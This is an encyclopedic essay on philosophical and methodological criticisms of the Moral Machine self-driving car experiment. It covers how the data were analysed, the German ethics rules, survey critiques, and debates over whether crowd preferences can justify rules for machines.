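# Philosophical criticisms of the Moral Machine experiment and of crowdsourced machine ethics

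## What the Moral Machine asked, what it found and what it was for

The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and psychologists at other universities opened it in June 2016 and asked visitors from all over the world to decide, case by case, who should die. They published the results in the journal *Nature* in 2018. The game is probably the best-known example of crowdsourced machine ethics, the practice of collecting moral judgements from many people to inform how machines behave. It has had critics from the start. Some object that its dilemmas look nothing like driving, some that a majority opinion does not justify a rule, and some that using the answers would build prejudice into cars. Its defenders reply that regulators need to know what the public thinks, whatever they decide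 to do about it.

### The trolley problem

The game is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in papers from 1976 and 1985. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a well-known variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

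Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people accept the switch and refuse the push. Philosophers used such pairs to test moral principles against intuitions. A principle that counts only deaths treats the two cases alike, so anyone who judges them differently has to find another moral difference or give up one of the judgements. Psychologists later used the same cases to study how people actually make moral decisions. The Moral Machine belongs with the psychological studies because it records which outcome people choose but not their reasons.

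### One session of the game

A player in the main mode of the game gets thirteen dilemmas. Each consists of two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one drawing the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills the other group. Each group has one to five members from a set of twenty characters that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a male and a female doctor, executives, athletes, a "large" man and woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The player answers by clicking on one of the drawings. At the end, the site shows which character the player spared most often and how the player's priorities compare with everyone else's.

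In one example from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. The software also varies three more factors in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million possible dilemmas. Age, gender, fitness and status are personal features of the possible victims, while the number of people at risk and whether the car must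 swerve are situational features of the crash.

Each Moral Machine scenario is a forced choice, a survey question that allows only two answers, here killing one group or the other. The car cannot brake, and a player who would rather not answer can only leave the site. Players also cannot ask the car to treat both groups equally, an omission central to the criticism by Bigman and Gray (2020) in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explained that they had deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, because players would have picked it to avoid the hard choice. In the game, every death is certain, and so is the identity of each pedestrian, such as a doctor or a criminal. Awad and colleagues conceded that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and said that it kept the project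 tractable.

### How to read the numbers

A single click is not enough to identify a player's motive. A player who lets the car drive on in the example above may want to save the younger group, side with passengers, blame the pedestrians for crossing illegally, or dislike swerving. The researchers therefore randomised the dilemmas. Over millions of them, the young are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and may be in or out of the car's path, so these other influences average out and the effect of age remains.

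The resulting figure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE): how much more often players spare characters with one feature than characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varies. For age it is 0.49. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, and exactly one of them survives. If players spare the younger group with probability *p*, they spare the older group with probability 1 − *p*, and the AMCE is the difference:

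*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so *p* = 0.745.

Out of every thousand such choices, then, about 745 spare the younger group and 255 the older.

This is a share of choices, not of people. It would be the same whether three quarters of the players always saved the young or every player did so three times out of four. "Young" is also relative, since the age dilemmas include children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly.

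The size of each effect depends on the design too. In the main data, the age dilemmas never set old people against old people. The team later added a few like-against-like dilemmas but kept them out of the main results. In the supplement to the study, Awad and colleagues estimated that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species but leave the effect of number unchanged. When both groups are old, age cannot sway the choice, so averaging in such cases lowers the age effect from 0.49 to about 0.25 without any player changing their mind. The direction of each effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size or its rank among the nine.

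### What players chose

The *Nature* article gives the age effect as a number and shows the others as bars on a chart. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine. The last column below uses the same arithmetic as the age example.

| Players tended to spare | rather than | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans | pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| more lives | fewer lives | 0.51 | 75.5% |
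| the young | the old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| lawful pedestrians | jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| people of higher status | people of lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| the fit | the less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| women | men | 0.12 | 56% |
| pedestrians | passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| those the car would miss by staying on course | those it would miss by swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The status figure in practice compares executives with homeless people. Players saved the higher-status side in about two choices out of three, a preference as strong as the one for people who obey the traffic signal. A separate analysis ranked the characters by how often players spared each one compared with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog and above the cat.

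Awad and colleagues worked at a new scale, collecting 39.61 million decisions from some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. But the participants selected themselves by visiting the site. About 70% of those who filled in an optional demographic survey were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the team reweighted the American answers to match census data, only the preference for pedestrians changed much. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only one country and assumes that, for example, older women who played the game think like older women who didn't, which the researchers called a strong assumption.

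They also compared groups of players. Age, gender, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of the preferences but not their direction, and differences between countries were larger. The 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents fell into three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, and France with some countries it once ruled). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where players also showed a marked preference for women and for the fit. The preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with larger gaps between rich and poor.

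### What the data were for

Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of public preferences. Their reason was that if ethicists agreed on a solution and citizens rejected it, people would refuse to buy self-driving cars or to tolerate them on the roads, and the benefits of the technology would be lost. They did not propose letting the public vote on whom cars should kill, although the study is easy to read that way. They wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that, with a sample like theirs, nobody should take the data as the final word on what societies prefer. In the supplement they denied that they valued any human above another or wanted cars to discriminate by any of the categories in the game.

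The team has held this position since. In their 2020 article, Awad and colleagues wrote that policy experts, not a referendum, should regulate ethical trade-offs. Experts might use public preferences to break a tie, or to prepare for opposition when they decide against those preferences. In their view, the responses were not sufficient "on their own" to inform how cars are programmed. Awad was blunter in remarks that Knight Science Journalism reported: "We don't believe [the users' decisions] should be implemented."

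Still, the original article does contain the more ambitious claims that critics attribute to it. Awad and colleagues picked out the three strongest preferences, for humans, for more lives and for the young, as possible "essential building blocks for machine ethics", though they immediately offered the weaker alternative that these were at least topics for policymakers to consider. Near the end they described machine ethics as a chance to decide as a community what is right and wrong, and then to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that the data merely inform experts. In the accepted manuscript, which they deposited at MIT, they also hoped that the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. That line would have helped reconcile the two, but the published version omits it.

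### The German rules

At the time, the results could be compared with only one official document, the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The federal transport minister had appointed the commission's fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car executives and a bishop. They drew up twenty rules, two of which bear directly on the game.

Rule 7 gives human life top priority, so where harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to animals or property if that can prevent injury to people. The players agreed. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. The players disagreed with the Commission on this, most sharply over age. Awad and colleagues concluded that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when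 a car sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that Germany should change its rule. This is the clearest example of how they meant the data to be used.

The Ethics Commission's Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad and colleagues reported strong public agreement with such programming, but the Commission held that it could be justified only if it lowered the risk for every road user equally, before anyone knew who the victims would be. Compulsory vaccination similarly lowers everyone's risk, although it will harm a few people whom nobody can name in advance. The members refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several, and they could not reach a consensus on cases where several lives were already under immediate threat. Moral Machine players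 choose with both groups already on the screen, so a large majority for saving more lives does not show support for programming that meets the Commission's condition.

A deeper disagreement concerns Rule 8, which the *Nature* article does not discuss. Under this rule, a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, and nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Awad and colleagues started from the opposite conviction, that however rare such cases are, "we need to agree beforehand how they should be solved". The players' answers cannot settle which view is right, because every player has to answer as though a solution were available.

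Anyone judging whether a survey like this may guide a machine therefore needs to ask whether its dilemmas resemble the decisions a real self-driving car makes. They also need to ask whether the answers show what people want, and whether that would be a reason to do what they want. Finally, they need to ask what would happen if every car followed the resulting rule, as might happen if someone adopted the existing proposal to turn the players' choices into a voting system.

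## Whether the dilemmas resemble the decisions of a real self-driving car

Critics argue that the dilemmas are unrealistic in four ways: cars almost never face a forced choice between victims, the game provides certainty that no car has, it gives its characters traits no car can detect, and it leaves out most of what a car can do. A reply that answers one of these objections may not answer another.

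### How rare is a forced choice?

A car faces a Moral Machine dilemma only if several things go wrong at once. Awad and colleagues themselves listed the premises in their 2020 article: the car is driving too fast in view of a pedestrian crossing, its brakes fail, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stand there as if paralysed. They accepted that this combination is extremely improbable.

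Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes two arguments that go further. Rebecca Davnall argues that a car with working brakes always does best to brake hard rather than swerve. That argument explains why the Moral Machine's dilemmas depend on brake failure. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. His argument depends partly on the computer's speed, so it may weaken as computers get faster.

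Awad and colleagues replied that a rare crash can still matter a great deal. The few self-driving crashes up to then had received far more media coverage than all the other crashes of the same year, and a single real trolley case could badly damage public trust. That is a good reason for regulators to have an explanation ready. But Furey and Hill (2020) think the game adds to public fear by making such crashes prominent. Some months earlier, Awad and colleagues had reported that their surveys found no evidence that exposure to these dilemmas puts people off self-driving cars.

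In an earlier paper, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, members of the team had also argued that programmers need decision rules for such situations even if they never arise. They are right in that a car will always do something, but the rule could be "brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane", which doesn't require ranking the people involved.

### What driverless taxis have run into

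Driverless taxis now have a long enough record to compare with the dilemmas. Waymo, the largest American operator, passed 200 million miles in February 2026 (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). Operators must report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, including any collision with a vulnerable road user and any crash that puts someone in hospital (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

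Accounts of nine Waymo crashes between June and November 2026 contain nothing like a forced choice between victims. In six of the nine, the Waymo was yielding, slowing down or standing still. In Scottsdale, a speeding SUV hit a car waiting at a red light, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Machine Record also reports that in Phoenix, an oncoming car hit one of two stopped Waymos and pushed it into the other; in Las Vegas, an SUV ran into the back of a Waymo slowing for a stop sign; and in Miami Beach, a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then flew into a stationary Waymo.

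The worst injuries to pedestrians had little to do with the Waymo cars' actions. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) that a human driver in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and the man died. In Los Angeles, a car struck a woman, then crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record.

The remaining accounts do involve decisions about risk. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that a Waymo yielded to a pedestrian and a driver following too closely ran into it. Yielding made the pedestrian safer but exposed the people in both vehicles to a rear-end collision. The Machine Record describes two other crashes. In Los Angeles, a Waymo slowed down when a speeding SUV came at it on the wrong side of the road, and the SUV hit it head-on. In New Orleans,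 a Waymo moved left around debris on a narrowed street before its test driver took over and hit a fire hydrant. When to slow down and how much room to leave on each side are ordinary driving decisions, and each one shifts some risk from one person to another.

The nine crashes aren't a random sample, though. Waymo wrote most of the underlying accounts and did not report which manoeuvres its software had rejected. Near misses may go unreported.

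Even if a search of all 200 million miles found no forced choice, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of miles) would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 67 million miles. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so there could still be as many as 45,000 forced choices annually if every car were driverless. The crash evidence fits the view that forced choices are rare, but it can't yet show that they are too rare to matter. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) argues that the experiment has a deeper fault than the rarity of its dilemmas.

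### Certainty and probability

The Moral Machine presents every death as certain. Goodall (2020) argues in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that on real roads, experts can confidently predict the outcome of only the most catastrophic crashes. Schuessler's *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment* is devoted to this issue.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains what a car does instead of choosing between known outcomes. Her model is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of acting step by step with incomplete information. At each moment the world is in some state, which includes where everyone is and how fast they are moving. The car can't observe that state directly. It has only sensor readings, which are incomplete and slightly out of date, so it works with a belief, meaning a probability for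 each possible state. It takes an action, the world changes, new readings come in and the car updates its belief. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a self-driving car estimates a 20% probability that a child is standing behind a parked van. The car can slow down a little rather than decide whom to hit. This delays the trip slightly but gives the car a better view, and a moment later the probability may be 2% or 90%. A Moral Machine dilemma begins when it is too late for any of these earlier decisions to help.

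Roff also concludes that a system that learns from rewards would have to go through trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that somebody would have to tell it which outcome was right. In her words, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) adds that rare, high-risk events are especially hard for systems that need many examples.

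Roff proposed the POMDP as the most likely model for such cars, not as a description of any company's software, and she noted that engineers have to approximate because they often can't compute exact solutions. Her main point doesn't depend on these details, since any planner that relies on sensors has to work with probabilities. But her account still allows for something like the trolley problem, because somebody has to decide how to weigh a collision with a cyclist against one with a truck. Roff herself wants people to question the engineers who choose these objectives.

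The game's answers can't supply those weights, because a click shows which death a player thinks is worse but not how much worse. Suppose Ana and Ben both always save a child over an elderly man, so their answers are identical, but Ana thinks the child's death is 1.1 times as bad and Ben thinks it is ten times as bad. Now suppose a car must either kill the man for certain or take a 50% risk of killing the child. If both multiply harm by probability, Ana counts the risk to the child as 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, against 1 for the man, and would take the risk. Ben counts it as 0.5 × 10 = 5 and would have the car kill the man. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Colin Klein raised this problem on the day the results came out, in *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, an article for The Conversation.

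### What a car can see

In Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?*, the philosopher Pamela Robinson pointed out that a self-driving car won't know who is a doctor or a criminal. It also may not know whether a collision would be fatal. *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) reports that even human players, some relatives of one author, disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and so about what the car should do.

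This objection applies much more strongly to some of the nine factors than to others. A car can usually count the people ahead and tell whether they are on the road or inside a vehicle. It can often tell a child from an adult, though not reliably if the adult is small. It has no realistic way to tell a person's social status. The objection also depends on the technology, and it might not apply to a car that could identify faces or nearby phones. Anyone who thinks a car shouldn't favour executives over homeless people needs a reason that would hold even for such a car. The German rule against distinctions by personal features doesn't depend on what sensors can do.

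### The options left out

The designers left out slowing and stopping, which the cars mostly did in the 2026 crashes. Awad and colleagues replied that simple cases isolate the principles behind people's judgements, while realistic ones would mix so many influences that the results would apply only to very specific circumstances. They are right about the method, because if everyone chose to brake, researchers would not learn whether age matters to players. But the experiment then measures only what players want once braking has failed.

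Furey and Hill object that players see only cases that make saving the most lives look right. They describe three that don't. "Large man" is a version of the push from the bridge, which most people refuse. In "Children", saving five strangers means diverting the trolley onto your own four children, and most people think you may refuse. In "Seatbelt", a self-driving car that can't stop will hit a vehicle whose passenger wears no seatbelt unless it swerves into one whose passenger does. Swerving would save more lives on average, because the belted passenger is more likely to survive, but it seems wrong to punish people for wearing a seatbelt.

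Furey and Hill infer that people do not, on reflection, believe that a car should simply minimise deaths. People also care how the car saves lives, whose lives it saves, and whether its rule rewards recklessness. This bears on what the Moral Machine researchers had called a social dilemma: people approve of cars that minimise deaths but want to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Furey and Hill argue that if people don't think a car should simply minimise deaths, the moral car and the car that sells are no longer in conflict. The game would then have created needless resistance to a technology that saves lives.

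The argument is only partly convincing. "Large man" and "Children" show that the preference for saving more lives doesn't extend to every way of saving them. But Furey and Hill relied on earlier research and did not test driving versions on players. The game is also less one-sided than they suggest. It varies whether pedestrians cross legally, and players favoured those who did, which is close to the point of "Seatbelt". Their last step is the weakest, because parents may be entitled to spare their own children, but manufacturers don't have that relationship with their customers.

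### What paired cases can show

Paulo and colleagues consider the most promising defence of unrealistic cases to be one based on the difference between people's responses to two similar cases, rather than on either response alone. If players spare pedestrians more often when the signal is green than when it is red, the unrealistic brake failure can't explain the difference, because both cases include it. The Moral Machine allows such comparisons on a huge scale by randomising everything else. Paulo and colleagues think the defence works for the game in principle, perhaps after minor design changes, though philosophers still dispute it for thought experiments in general.

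Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) also defends trolley cases against the charge that they won't happen. As Nyholm explains, Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists although it doesn't describe every real gas. The comparison is helpful, but physicists also know roughly when real gases depart from the law. The Moral Machine includes no cases with working brakes or uncertain deaths, so it can't show how far players' preferences would shift in them. It can show that legality influences people's choices, but not how much extra risk they think a jaywalker should bear.

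### Sharing small risks over millions of journeys

Awad and colleagues' most important reply is that the dilemma stands for a statistical trolley problem, the question of how small risks should be shared among road users over millions of journeys. In their example, a car in a middle lane passes between a truck and a cyclist, and leaving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to the truck. Nobody dies in a typical pass, but a policy that governs billions of passes will affect who dies. An essay from the London School of Economics, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), criticises the Moral Machine for considering only one car's viewpoint.

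Awad and colleagues gave invented figures to show what is at stake. The percentages below follow from them.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total | Fall in passenger deaths | Fall in cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 | | |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 | 81% | 75% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 | 99% | 5% |

Both programs save 80 lives. Switching from A to B would save 14 more passengers at the cost of 14 more cyclists.

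The game's data offer little guidance on this choice. The strong preference for saving more lives favors neither program. The game has no cyclists, but if they count as pedestrians, the preference for pedestrians over passengers favors program A. That preference is weak, though, and comes from cases in which one side was certain to die. Players never judged how unequally a safety gain may be distributed, or whether cyclists should bear risks for the benefit of people in cars. The German Ethics Commission's condition, that programming must lower everyone's risk equally, is more useful here. If people drive and cycle as much as before, A comes close to meeting it and B falls far short. Awad and colleagues accepted that their data "do not solve" the statistical problem, but called the data a useful starting point for experiments on it.

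Data from real self-driving cars are beginning to offer evidence of how the safety gains are distributed among road users. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. These totals don't show who benefited. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports a more useful 2025 study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, which separated eleven types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such breakdowns can show which road users gain most, but not what share of the gain each ought to have.

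Researchers can survey people directly about how a self-driving car should distribute risk. Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany where in its lane the car should drive when moving to one side would reduce the risk to one road user but increase it for another. Respondents considered both how likely a collision was and how severe it would be.

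## Whether the answers show what people want, and whether that can justify a rule

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray suspected that Moral Machine players favoured women, the fit and the well-off because the game gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. In 2019 they ran three surveys to test this. The first had 2,352 participants, in American and British samples that roughly matched each country's population. It replaced the drawings with eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each factor in the game except humans against pets. About half the participants had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

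When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but when they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. The 87.7% is far above the 56% in the Moral Machine, probably because the question mentioned only gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. When the choice was between children and the elderly, Paulo and colleagues report from the supplementary data, the share who saved the children fell from 96.1% to 22.2% once equal treatment was an option, and 77.3% chose equality.

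The wording helped the equality answer, though, because the other two answers mentioned killing and this one didn't, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. For the second survey, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed the third answer to say that the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering whether it is a man or a woman. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). People were more divided on age and law-breaking. While 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age, 38.8% wanted it to save the young. A smaller majority, 53.1%, wanted it to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Few wanted it to ignore the number of lives at stake, and 81.6% chose saving more lives.

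In the third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on situational features, such as how many people were at risk, and the other's depended on personal features too. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents had to accept or reject all the personal features together. Anyone who wanted a car to protect children but not to favour the rich had to reject the second car.

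### How far the two methods disagree

In a reply that *Nature* published with the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that "treat equally" could just as accurately read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that on half of the questions, support for the equality answer fell by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first survey to the second. The second survey also used a different and less representative panel, which may have contributed to the drop along with the wording. But support for ignoring gender hardly changed.

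They also argued that players who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves. The two outcomes in every dilemma differed in at least one other respect, so these players could have chosen on that basis, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

This argument allows a rough comparison. If people who want a car to ignore age also ignore it when they play, and people who want it to save the young always save them, Bigman and Gray's second survey implies an AMCE of about 0.39 for age. This is the 38.8% who would save the young minus the 0.1% who would save the old. Less consistent players would lower the figure, so it is an upper limit. The table applies the same calculation to the other features.

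| Feature | Wanted the car to ignore it | Highest AMCE this allows | AMCE in the Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 92.6% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| fitness | 88.8% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| status | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| age | 61.1% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| number of lives | 17.9% | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The two methods had different participants, so small gaps between their results mean little. For age, the results are closer than the dispute suggests. A large minority who always save the young can produce most of the effect, so the average can strongly favor the young even if most people want cars to ignore age. For status, the game's effect is more than twice the ceiling, so many players probably used status to choose between victims although they wouldn't want a car to do so.

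Awad and colleagues' own data support this. After the thirteen dilemmas, players could set how much each of nine factors should matter, using sliders whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, status, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. The team concluded that only status showed a clear gap between what players did and what they said they wanted, and that players would "probably be unhappy" if a car acted on that bias.

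But each slider started at the site's rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the user's own choices, rather than in the middle. Paulo and colleagues suspect a consistency bias, since people may be reluctant to contradict the choices they have just made. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted, for each slider, only the users who had moved it, but those users had also started from estimates based on their earlier choices. The bias would make the age result less reliable but the status result more reliable, because users moved towards equality on status despite the bias.

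It's also unclear what people mean by equality. Paulo and colleagues distinguish a car that disregards personal features and stays on course from a car that in effect tosses a coin. If the car must hit either one person or five, a coin toss kills three people on average, while saving the five kills one. Participants who chose equality may not have wanted that result, and some may have wanted to leave the decision to experts. The surveys are fairly clear evidence that people reject ranking by gender, fitness and status, but much weaker evidence of what they would like instead.

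### From "people prefer" to "the car should"

Bigman and Gray asked what would have happened if the game had made players choose between black and white people. The answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) consider the harder case of a culture that really does value a minority's lives less. Rules based on an accurate survey would build this prejudice into the cars. Designers can leave race out of the scenarios, as the Moral Machine team did, but then they have made an ethical choice that did not come from the public. Kim and colleagues argue that the resulting data are an inaccurate record of the culture, and that nobody has justified them as ethics.

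Their general charge is that designers commit the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what is right from how things are. Their example is "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical". They see no fallacy in using Moral Machine data to summarise a culture's preferences, but they do see one in concluding from that summary that a car ought to act on them, because even aggregated preferences "amount to facts".

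*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* also points out that an extra moral premise would close the logical gap. Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. A more modest premise is that a regulator should choose the rule the public prefers from among those that are morally acceptable on other grounds. This fits the role that Awad and colleagues gave their data, as information for experts and sometimes as a tie-breaker. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of Awad's team, regretting that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences to the Ethics Commission, "especially when the specialists disagreed". Using preferences this way does not commit the fallacy, but somebody else still has to decide which rules are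 acceptable.

The philosopher John Harris thinks the team claimed far more. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), Harris attributes to them an argument in four steps: they find out what the public prefers, assure manufacturers and buyers that cars that follow these preferences have the best solutions, treat public agreement as a moral licence, and infer that it's permissible to program cars to kill people outside in order to protect the car and its occupants. Harris rejects every step. He argues that majorities can be wrong, and compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer the answer to be. He also argues that public morality grew slowly out of history, literature and experience, and that quick reactions to a computer game can't replace it.

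The reconstruction is only partly fair. The sentence about machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" gives it some support, but the team expressly denied that public agreement settles policy. The last step also doesn't fit the data, because players slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

Harris also appeals to English law. In 1884, a court refused to accept necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy. If starving sailors may not kill an innocent person to survive, Harris sees no reason to let a car do it. Paulo and colleagues reply that democracies can change their laws, and that what voters want is a legitimate reason to do so within the limits of constitutional rights. They add that a preference isn't immoral merely because it conflicts with current law.

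They add that other legal systems judge necessity differently. In a classic German example, a drowning sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them. The act is illegal but goes unpunished, because the law can't require people to sacrifice themselves. This example helps carmakers little, since a programmer's own life isn't at stake, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the conservative view in Germany limits the excuse to people who are themselves in danger. Their better point is that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule in advance, with time to deliberate.

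Paulo and colleagues respond to the objection that majorities are fallible by saying that philosophers are fallible too. They cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. They also object that the flat-Earth comparison presupposes a single true morality, which relativists deny. But relativism is a weak defence of this survey, because even if moral truth depends on what a society believes, a click in an online game may not express such a belief. Paulo and colleagues also concede that a majority may want to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, in which case "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow", but they don't explain how to do this.

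According to Rigley's (2022) summary in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Hubert Etienne argues that players respond at first sight, without debating the cases, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". That seems right about the game, but it's a reason to consult people better rather than not at all. Etienne also argues that responsibility breaks down when a machine that isn't a moral agent makes ethical decisions. If so, the problem would affect any rule for unavoidable crashes, including one written by philosophers, and a law could still hold the manufacturer responsible.

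### Testing public views against moral theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a way to decide which public preferences to dismiss. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, in which a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public. Policymakers first discard answers that depend on mood, wording or an unrepresentative sample. Then, ideally after citizens' juries have discussed the issue, policymakers and experts compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. On this view, there is a strong case for letting a preference shape policy if several theories support it, but none if most reasonable theories reject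 it, however popular it is.

They tried this on the Moral Machine with three theories. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask which rule you would choose if you didn't know which of the people involved you would be. Kantians refuse to sacrifice one person's rights for the good of others. All three theories reject gender as a criterion, which rules out the preference for sparing women.

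The public's preference for saving more lives survives comparison with ethical theory, because utilitarians and contractualists share it. Savulescu (2025) illustrates the contractualist reasoning in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* with two lifeboats, one carrying one person and the other carrying five. A rescuer has time to reach only one boat. If you are equally likely to be any of the six people, a rule of saving the five gives you a 5/6 chance of living, while a coin toss gives you 1/2. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss.

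They left age to further deliberation. Utilitarians and contractualists would generally save a child over an 80-year-old, who has fewer years ahead, but the case for saving a 10-year-old over a 20-year-old is much weaker. Savulescu later leaned towards giving the young priority but denied that the argument was definitive. Harris wanted moral theory alone to guide policy. Savulescu agrees that a solution needs reasons but points out that philosophers have no agreed theory to apply.

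The procedure gives a reason to dismiss some majority views, which Paulo and colleagues lacked. But its screening stage was too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data fairly robust partly because written and pictorial dilemmas gave the same results. That check tests whether the format of the dilemmas affected the answers, but it doesn't address Bigman and Gray's objection that players had only two options. The later stage also depends on which theories are included. With these three, Kantians are outvoted two to one on whether to save the greater number, and another selection might give a different result. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases in which some theories support a widespread preference and others oppose it. Age is such a case, and it's the one on which the players and the German rules disagree most.

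### Crowd answers as a test of machines

Researchers also use the players' answers to grade machines, a practice Travis LaCroix criticises in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. A benchmark in machine learning is a dataset plus a measure of performance, such as a collection of labelled photographs and the percentage that a program labels correctly. A moral dilemma, unlike a photograph, has no agreed correct answer to score against. If researchers use the majority's choice instead, they substitute survey data for moral facts, and the score measures how closely a machine matches average opinion.

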